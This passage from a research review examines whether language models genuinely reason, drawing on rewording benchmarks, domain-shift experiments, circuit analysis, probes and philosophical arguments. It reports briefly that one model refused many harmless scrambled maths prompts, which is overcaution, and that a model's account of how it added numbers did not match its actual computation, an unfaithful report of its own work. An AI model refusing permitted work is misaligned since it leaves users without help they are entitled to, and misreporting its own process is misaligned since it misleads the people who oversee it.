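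They also noticed that the variants could be harder. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template uses a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all the sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with more realistic numbers and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

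Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that accounts for similarities between variants of the same template. Only eight of the 20 showed a significant effect. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

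The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop in accuracy disappeared when it wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to the computer. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in its prompt listed the given quantities before solving the problem. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. So the original conclusion may be right for some models, but the drop alone doesn't establish it.

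### Counting the answers that change

Comparing a model's accuracy on original and reworded problems doesn't show how many answers switched between right and wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems in both forms, and rewording turns 30 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers (4.8%) switched.

McNemar's test checks whether the changes favour one direction. If rewording makes the problems neither harder nor easier, the 48 changes should split roughly like 48 coin tosses. With $b$ answers that turn wrong and $c$ that turn right, the test computes

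$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-18)^2}{30+18} = 3.0$$

A result is usually called significant if the test statistic exceeds 3.84, which would happen by chance alone about 5% of the time. The 1.2-point drop here could easily be noise. The test ignores problems that the model gets right in both wordings or wrong in both, so differences in difficulty between problems don't distort the comparison.

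McNemar's test can't show whether 4.8% is a lot. If 200 of 1,000 answers turned wrong and another 200 turned right, the statistic would be 0, although 40% of the outcomes had changed. Some answers also change when the wording stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers should therefore run the original wording twice and count the outcomes that change.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token. They tested 13 models on mathematical and factual questions, with several paraphrases of each. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but some models' answers switched between right and wrong on up to 23% of questions. A slight change in the prompt can decide between two answers that are almost equally probable, so a switch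 doesn't have to mean that the model misunderstood the new wording.

### Where recent models stand

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, each an original and a reworded variant. The model answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants correctly. After rewording, 18 correct answers (1.8%) became wrong and five wrong answers became right. McNemar's test gives 7.3 for these counts, well above the threshold for statistical significance. But the test treats the pairs as independent, and they come from only 100 templates. Each original appears about ten times, so one awkward template could account for several of the 18, and the test overstates the evidence.

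Larger numbers don't seem to explain these errors. When Haiku wrote a Python program for each problem, 31 answers turned wrong and 14 turned right, so leaving the arithmetic to a program didn't help. The wording of some variants may explain the errors better. In one, a man buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis" just after buying more cannolis, and it's unclear which number of cannolis this means. The programs failed on 9 of the 11 versions of this problem, while written reasoning failed on 2.

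Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, rewrote 130 high-school competition problems four times each, changing the names, settings, variables and phrasing but keeping the numbers, and tested 34 models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7% on the originals to 96.9% on the rewrites, a drop equivalent to one problem out of 130. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. The largest drop was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

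Small tests of strong models are hard to interpret because a single problem can account for a change in accuracy. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the AIME 2026 problems lowered the accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B from 90% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

### When the new problem isn't equivalent

A rewording can change the answer by accident. Kirtane and colleagues illustrate their method with two dog walkers, Denali with 16 dogs and Nate with 12, who earn money for each dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on $4x$ more dogs or Nate handed over $x$ of his dogs to Denali:

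$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x}, \qquad x = 5$$

In the rewritten problem, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio is now between her first editions and his signed copies, and Bob gives $y$ signed copies to Alice. The answer key still has 5. But a signed copy needn't be a first edition, and if Alice still has 16 first editions after the gift, the equation becomes

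$$\frac{16+4y}{12} = \frac{16}{12-y}, \qquad y = 8$$

A model that took the new wording literally would lose a mark for it.

Paraphrases that change the meaning may be common. *FormInv* (2026) audited 15 paraphrases from its own dataset of theorems and found that 7 had changed the meaning. Faghih and colleagues checked theirs more carefully, and people agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs had the same meaning. Even so, the remaining few per cent could explain much of the typical drop of about 5 points on school mathematics. GPT-4.1's average accuracy there fell by 4.3 points across the paraphrases, but the accuracy of its most common answer fell by only 0.4 points. We would expect this pattern if an occasional paraphrase were faulty, though occasional slips by the model would also produce it.

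### Adding irrelevant sentences

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to each problem. Some were general statements without numbers, and others came from different GSM8K problems and contained numbers. For the last two columns of the table, the researchers added twice as many sentences as the problem originally had.

| Model | Original | One sentence with numbers | Many with numbers | Many without numbers |
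|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% | 39.6% |

The smallest Gemma model lost 51.55 points at the highest dose, the largest drop in the study. The commercial models lost only 3 to 4 points at that dose. On harder competition problems, they lost 5 to 10 points.

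The added sentences were clearly more harmful when they contained numbers, but sentences from other mathematics problems also look like part of the task. In one example, o3 correctly worked out how many ruined castles in Scotland are unmanned, then added up a payment plan and counted some paintball guns from the sentences that followed the question. It may have mistaken those sentences for further questions rather than failed to reason about the original one.

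A similar ambiguity affects GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats that test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones, and accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 judged whether each added clause was truly irrelevant. On the 117 problems that passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

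The study concludes that the models had reasonably treated the other clauses as relevant. This is plausible for some of them, such as a remark that a referee later counted three baskets as two-pointers. But the filter also removed "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which most readers would ignore. Such a strict filter may discard clauses that mislead a model but not a careful person. The result shows that these models can ignore a plainly irrelevant number, but not how they handle an irrelevant number that seems to matter.

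### Removing the question

Sun and colleagues also deleted the last sentence of each GSM8K problem, which usually contains the question. The models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time, with GPT-4o highest at 36.6%. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised the problems, because the models' working matched what they wrote for the complete versions.

But the question is often easy to guess. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. A reader who knows school mathematics will probably guess that the missing question asks for his profit.

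Changing the numbers as well would help separate the two explanations. A model that has memorised the answer should give the old one, while a model that guesses the question should work out the new one. Researchers could also test how many of the missing questions people can guess.

### Scrambling the text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the scrambling when this wasn't obvious. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts.

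Much of this probably measures how well a model can read the rearranged text. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from mistakes in restoring the text or from the effort of restoring it. The researchers also counted a solution as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so a model that uses many tokens to unscramble the text has fewer left for the mathematics.

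The unscrambling may also make the later reasoning worse. When Golikov and colleagues gave open models several ordinary problems in one prompt, accuracy on the last one fell as the number of earlier problems rose. In a better test, the model would write out the restored problem, and researchers would check that it's correct. They would then compare the model's solution with its solution to the same problem in a fresh prompt.

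A correct answer here could still come from memory, because once the model has restored the text, it is working on the published problem, with the same numbers and the same answer.

### From scores to reasoning

A model that fails when the wording changes slightly may still be able to reason, because people fail in this way too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a pupil who understood the mathematics would still solve a problem if the names in it changed, but they didn't test any pupils. Without people's results on the same altered problems, it's hard to say which mistakes rule out reasoning.

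Stable accuracy doesn't show that a model uses a general method, because it can also come from training on many variants of the same problems. Templates make such variants easy to produce, so a developer could train a model on thousands of versions of the problem about Oliver's kiwis. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a rewording test in Bangla, found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were the most stable and suggests that varied training may be the reason, but it didn't test this. Varied training might teach a model a general method or just a larger collection of specific ones, and a model with either could pass a test built from familiar templates. It is harder to prepare a model in this way for unfamiliar kinds of problem.

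## Does the ability carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problem?

A domain shift is a difference between the kind of problem a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. It is harder to handle than rewording because the procedure the model learned may no longer give the right answer. The model then has to find a new procedure or combine parts of ones it already knows.

The test only works if researchers know which kinds of problem the model was trained on. Developers of large models rarely publish their training data, which may cover much of the public web, so a puzzle that researchers find unusual may resemble problems in that data. Even a puzzle invented for the test can end up in training data once its inventors publish it.

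### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They mainly used two operations. One replaces every letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main experiments, each problem required two operations in a row. The model wrote the result of the first as its reasoning and the result of the second as its answer.

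When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got every solution right. One model was trained on every pair except moving the first letter twice, and it solved 0.01% of the problems with that pair. When the test included an operation that was not in the training, the model solved none of the problems.

On the missing pair, the written reasoning was always right but the answer was almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the model copied the most similar pair it had been trained on. Given APPLE, such a model correctly moves the first letter to the end to get PPLEA. It should then repeat that step and answer PLEAP, but it moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and answers CCYRN. The rare correct answers were accidents, because both operations turn ANAN into NANA and the model could pick the wrong operation and still answer correctly.

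The opposite happened when a model had practised the two operations in one order and had to use them in the other. Its reasoning was always wrong, but it still reached the right answer every time because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. When the team added a third operation, for which the order matters, the right answers disappeared too.

Changing the length of the strings caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four-letter answers. Their answers to five-letter problems were wrong by about one letter in five, which counts as complete failure under exact scoring. Adding, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, mostly when the change affected the string or the operations. This is expected, because such a change can alter the problem itself.

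The paper concludes that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. It also gives a theorem about the expected error on the test problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error, and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems. The last term allows for an unlucky sample of training examples, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. But the bound is only an upper limit. If none of the test problems could occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$. Any model would satisfy that, whether it had learned the operations perfectly or not at all, so the case for the mirage rests on the experiments.

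These are toy models, so the results may not apply to commercial ones. The results were similar for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, but these models differ from commercial ones in more than size. Training on three pairs of operations does little to favour a general rule for combining them, since three separate routines work just as well. Some small models can also handle new combinations. The eight-layer model that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts could combine them in new ways, as long as each fact had already been used in the right position.

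The models could also handle a missing combination after fine-tuning in which it made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that models depend on having seen similar examples. It could also mean that the models had already learned the separate operations and needed very little data to learn how to combine them.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the letter problems and found similar trends. But fine-tuning on a narrow task may itself produce narrow habits, so the result doesn't show whether these models can apply what they learned from ordinary text to an unfamiliar problem.

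### Planning puzzles without familiar names

Researchers can test large models by keeping the logic of a familiar task and replacing its usual words. In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. The model receives a formal list of the actions, with the conditions and effects of each. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces names like "stack" with meaningless words.

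Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 small puzzles in stages. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from 2024, solved 27 with the normal names and 16 with all the names replaced. It attempted every puzzle, but with the names replaced it more often wrote actions in the wrong form or tried them when their conditions weren't met. The sample is small, but the puzzles were otherwise the same, so the new names are the likely cause of the drop.

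Some early language models could not solve a single disguised puzzle. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which was later updated with newer models. They generated 45 new puzzles in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. A program checked the models' plans.

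| Model | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planning program in the study solved 234 problems whether or not the names were changed, because it doesn't use their meaning. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when the names were changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

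Gemini may have recognised some of the puzzles despite the replaced names, which could have let it use strategies it remembered. Its written reasoning often identified four of the domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. But replacing the names reduced the total it solved by seven both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never identified (from 141 to 134). Recognition therefore explains little of its success, unless it also recognised puzzles without mentioning it. Even where it recognised a domain, it wasn't relying on familiar names, because every name had been replaced.

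Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised puzzles and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures.

### Arithmetic in other bases

In base 7, the digits run from 0 to 6 and you carry at 7, so 66 + 50 = 146. A model that adds in base 10 out of habit would answer 116. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output converted the numbers to base 10 as 48 and 35, added them to get 83, and converted this back to 146. This is a sensible method that many people would use. But because the model can translate the problem into a familiar one, a right answer doesn't show that it can adapt its addition procedure to base 7.

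Wrong answers can be informative too. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a model that had to add 411 and 421200 in base 5. The paper lists its answer, 422211, as a failure because the correct sum is 422111. Adding in base 10 would have given 421611, so the model seems to have used base 5 and got one digit wrong, rather than failing to adapt at all.

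The choice of base also matters. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes bases 8 and 16, which are probably less of a domain shift than base 9 or 11 because programmers use them. Comparing bases by number of digits isn't entirely fair either, because the same number of digits covers different ranges, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out. The largest three-digit number in base 7 is only 342 in decimal.

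### New mathematics

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody has solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether $n$ variables, each true or false, can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the choices takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above 0.

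The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). With $m$ conditions, the new algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$. The proof checker Lean verified a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirms that Lean checked the intended statement. Szeider also calculates that the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. The result has no practical use yet, but the model can't have retrieved a published proof, because none existed.

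It is worth checking in each case whether the problem is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future (2026), the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

Proving a new theorem also doesn't necessarily mean solving an unfamiliar kind of problem. OpenAI's models later disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says a general-purpose reasoning model found the proof without special training in mathematics. But Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, said the proof needed no big new theories. The Decoder quotes him as expecting AI to solve more problems that require only existing theory and a lot of patience. Even so, the proof puts existing methods together in a new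 way, which the letter-string models could not do, so their failures are a poor guide to the systems that produce these proofs.

We learn much less from the proofs about how a model finds them. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. With that many attempts and a program that rejects false proofs, a system can succeed even if most of its reasoning is bad. The source of the ideas can also be in doubt. One of two mathematicians working on the same problem alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the methods were similar but denied that the mathematicians' work had any influence.

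A published proof is also not a record of the model's reasoning. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, called the first version of the refutation completely unreadable. The outside experts produced a clearer version before publication, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper.

### Do the same circuits still work?

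When the problem changes, a model might use the same internal mechanisms or different ones. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 base models on sums written in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and on the same sums written in words. This is a fairly mild change, but the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Their median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian.

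The team looked for each model's circuit, meaning the parts that produce its answer. They ran each sum alongside its opposite, such as 44 − 22, and estimated the effect of patching each MLP unit from one run into the other. Patching every unit separately would be slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

$$\text{score} \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{opposite}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

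Here $a$ is the unit's activation, and $m$ is how strongly the model prefers its answer to the original sum over its answer to the opposite one. The slope $\partial m/\partial a$ measures how a small change in $a$ affects $m$. The 1% of units with the highest scores on sums written in digits make up the numeric circuit.

On average, the circuit for English words shared about a quarter of its units with the numeric circuit, and the Spanish and Italian circuits shared roughly one in seven. The overlap expected by chance was one in a hundred. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian was not significant. Models almost always got a problem in words wrong if it hardly engaged the numeric circuit. They were more likely to be right when it did engage the circuit, but they still often failed.

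This suggests that the models' ability to add depends partly on reusing the numeric circuit. But a model has to read "forty-four" as a number before it can add, and low engagement may mean it failed at this earlier step. The researchers also note that they identified which units matter but did not identify the procedure those units carry out.

A circuit can fail in a new setting even though the full model succeeds. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. When both the start of the sentence and the expected completion changed, the circuits often stopped working, but the full models could still do the task, so other parts of the models must have contributed. If a circuit doesn't transfer, researchers need to test the whole model before concluding that it has lost the ability.

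A circuit that fails on another version of a task may still share much of its structure with the circuit that works there. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used the task in which a model must work out who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Anna and Tom. One version used names and the other replaced them with letters. In all three models, the circuit for each version failed on the other. For this pair of versions and one other pair that failed both ways, the overlap between circuits was 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.58 between circuits found from two halves of the same data, and 0.026 between random circuits.

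Sometimes only part of a circuit carries over. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) trained models to answer two-step questions and then taught them new facts. The models could often use a new fact for the first step, find the intermediate result and finish with an old fact. When the second step needed a new fact, they still found the intermediate result but couldn't reach the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model failed in the same way.

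### Do the same probes and directions still work?

Like Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, other predictors have lost accuracy on new tasks. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that neurons chosen to predict false answers in five models had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. This drop is also a reason to be cautious about the attention probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on one set of questions and used on another, and about applying a confidence direction outside the tasks used to find it.

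A probe's failure on new questions doesn't show that the information is missing from the model's activations. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained to detect correct answers on one set of questions had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on another set, so they ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Probes trained on the second set reached 0.99, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but in a direction almost at right angles to the one the first probes used. Training on several datasets together improved transfer considerably in the five instruction-tuned models tested.

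Retraining a probe in the new domain can show whether the model lacks the information there or stores it differently. It can't show that both probes detect the same thing, since each may rely on a quirk of its own dataset. In *U-Space* (2026), the AUROC of a linear probe for uncertainty fell from 0.754 to 0.616 on other benchmarks. When the researchers controlled for response length, it fell less, from 0.720 to 0.635. The probe had apparently relied in part on a link between uncertainty and length that didn't hold on the other benchmarks.

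Successful transfer has a similar weakness as evidence. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found that probes transferred well between financial and medical questions (AUROC 0.80 to 0.96) but less well to or from transport questions (0.52 to 0.74). The financial and medical questions may simply have resembled each other, since both involved regulations and numbers. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the sentence structure they shared.

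Researchers could make the test stricter by changing the sentence format as well as the subject, and by steering the model as well as probing it. They could extend the error-signal experiment proposed earlier in this way, by finding a direction in arithmetic problems and adding it to the model's activations during a logic puzzle.

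## Can any of these tests tell reasoning from a learned output policy?

A sceptic can accept that a model backtracks, solves reworded problems and explains its steps, and still deny that it reasons. The argument goes like this:

1. Training can make a network produce any behaviour that its examples contain or its rewards favour. This includes writing "Wait" after a mistake and giving the same answer when a problem is reworded.
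2. For any behaviour that researchers observe, there is some mapping from context to text that would produce it without computing the steps.
3. So no behaviour, however impressive, rules out such a mapping.

The claim about training is plausible given enough examples, such as solutions with "Wait" inserted after every mistake. It's less obvious that a model could handle open-ended questioning by mapping inputs to outputs without carrying out the steps.

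### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour, keeping only those in which the machine's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

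Block's machine answers sensibly whatever anyone types, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Some processes, such as looking up stored replies, don't count, though an intelligent system doesn't have to work like a human brain. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

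The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about what "intelligence" means.

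That reply works for a definition, but not for a claim about an actual model. A model with a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters can't store anything like $10^{1500}$ conversations, so if it responds sensibly to most of what people type, it must use the same parameters for many different inputs. The new proofs described earlier are also hard to explain by lookup.

A model could memorize the answers to small problems. For example, there are only about half a million sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and a model with 8 billion parameters could store all the answers. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to find out whether it does.

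### Between a table and an algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internal activity of four language models from 2021 to 2024 as they answered problems like "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last token, and the MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

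Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether a number was even. Each neuron contributed little, but many together made 158 the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these.

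They then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Disabling the neurons that should matter for each individual problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of unrelated neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The researchers defined the patterns after looking at the neurons, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. The models also read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it harder for them to learn a digit-by-digit method.

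Lindsey and colleagues found a more organised version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. The last-digit features were also active when no sum was written out, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal issue from its volume number.

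When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the attribution graph showed no such procedure. People often explain addition as carrying the 1, so Claude could have learned the explanation from text. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it added the numbers.

A set of heuristics that works on new problems could count as reasoning even if it uses memorised facts. The textbook method for addition uses them too, since it needs the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. That method works for numbers of any length because each column passes its carry to the next, so longer numbers are a good test of whether a model's heuristics are equally general.

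If reasoning means building intermediate results and using them, Claude reasons here in a small way, because its answer depends on the intermediate results "around 92" and "ends in 5". Llama has less of this structure, since most of its neurons add to the scores of possible answers independently. The Claude example also shows that a model's learned explanation of how it computed an answer can fail to match the actual computation.

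### Models trained on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether written steps need to relate to the problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, the record of an A* search for the shortest path, and the path itself. A* is a standard algorithm that keeps extending the most promising route. The record lists every cell it considers, so a program can check every step.

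For some models, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with another maze's search but kept its own correct path. The table shows how many test mazes the models solved.

| Training mazes | Written search in training | Same type of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
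| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Loops allowed | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled searches never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct searches. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making the searches more reliable. For the model trained on correct searches in mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

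This clearly shows that a model can write text in the form of a search, then give a right answer that doesn't come from that search. It is weaker evidence about models trained on correct searches. A single illegal step makes a search count as invalid, even if the rest is sound, and the validity check doesn't show whether the answer depends on the search. A model that relies on its written search can be misled by a mistake in it, while a model trained on irrelevant searches has learned to find the path without them. This might be why the shuffled searches sometimes gave better results. Changing a step in a correct search and seeing whether the path changes would test whether a model relies on its search.

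The extra tokens may have helped too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answered more accurately when meaningless text, such as dots or a count from 1 upwards, came between the question and the answer. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit in an older model. An irrelevant search could similarly give a maze model more tokens in which to compute the path.

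The result also depends on the task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models learned to solve artificial school mathematics problems whose steps a program could check. On problems that needed longer solutions, models trained on correct steps did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled steps. But even the steps written by the models trained on correct ones became less valid as the problems got longer. So the content of the steps a model is trained on can affect how well it generalises, even if the steps it writes are not a correct record of how it solves the problem.

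*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), by some of the maze researchers, argues more generally against treating such text as thought, but they object only to the idea that users can interpret it. Valmeekam and colleagues likewise accept that written steps can have a meaning people understand, and deny only that they must have one. Neither position conflicts with the evidence that some models compute intermediate results internally.

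### Several algorithms can fit the same network

Several incompatible explanations of how a model works can pass the same internal tests. Looking inside a model therefore may not answer the sceptic, even though a lookup table and an algorithm have different internal states.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

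$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A \land \neg B) \lor (\neg A \land B)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate results. For example, the first uses "at least one input is 1", and the second uses "only A is 1".

The researchers first looked for circuits that could do the task alone. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. To test a match, they swapped an intermediate result between two runs of the algorithm, made the corresponding swap in the network, and compared the outputs. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

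$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Both algorithms reached a perfect score of 1, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network. Larger networks generally allowed more explanations, while networks that learned several logical operations at once allowed fewer, at least up to four operations.

Language models are far larger and have more varied training, so these counts don't apply to them. But the problem doesn't seem limited to toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative subsets that could perform the same function were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

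Sometimes there are several explanations because the network does several things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on networks that add numbers and keep the remainder. Small changes to their training led them to learn different algorithms, and some ran several imperfect ones in parallel. Claude's two routes from Dallas to Austin may be a similar case, and if so, it would be a mistake to look for a single true algorithm.

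### When the mapping does the work

Another difficulty is choosing how to map an algorithm onto a network. An intermediate result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a mapping to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any output.

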